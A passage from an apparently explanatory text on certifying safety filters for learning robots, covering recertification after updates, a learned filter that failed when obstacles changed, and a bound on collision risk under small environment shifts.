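| Conformal threshold | The share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm | Needs new data, unless the dangerous cases come from the same distribution as before | Needs new data |
| Test of the complete system | Runs like those tested | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |

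If the agent keeps learning after a test of the complete system, each update produces an uncertified policy. Repeating 299 one-hour runs for 100 versions would take 29,900 hours. It is more practical to rely on a filter with a worst-case guarantee during training, where one is available, and to certify the final version after learning stops. Changing the backup policy or the threshold also requires a new test, because the robot will then enter different states.

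Changes in the environment are harder to notice. Knoedler and colleagues' learned filter was safe in all 100 test runs, which on its own would support a safety rate of at least 97 per cent, but only 11 per cent of runs were safe after they changed the obstacles. A weaker guarantee still holds if the change affects few enough runs. If at most 2 per cent of runs would turn out differently, for instance because a door that used to stay shut is now occasionally open, the collision probability can rise by at most 2 percentage points. To use this rule, the engineer needs recordings from the changed corridor that show how often the door is open.
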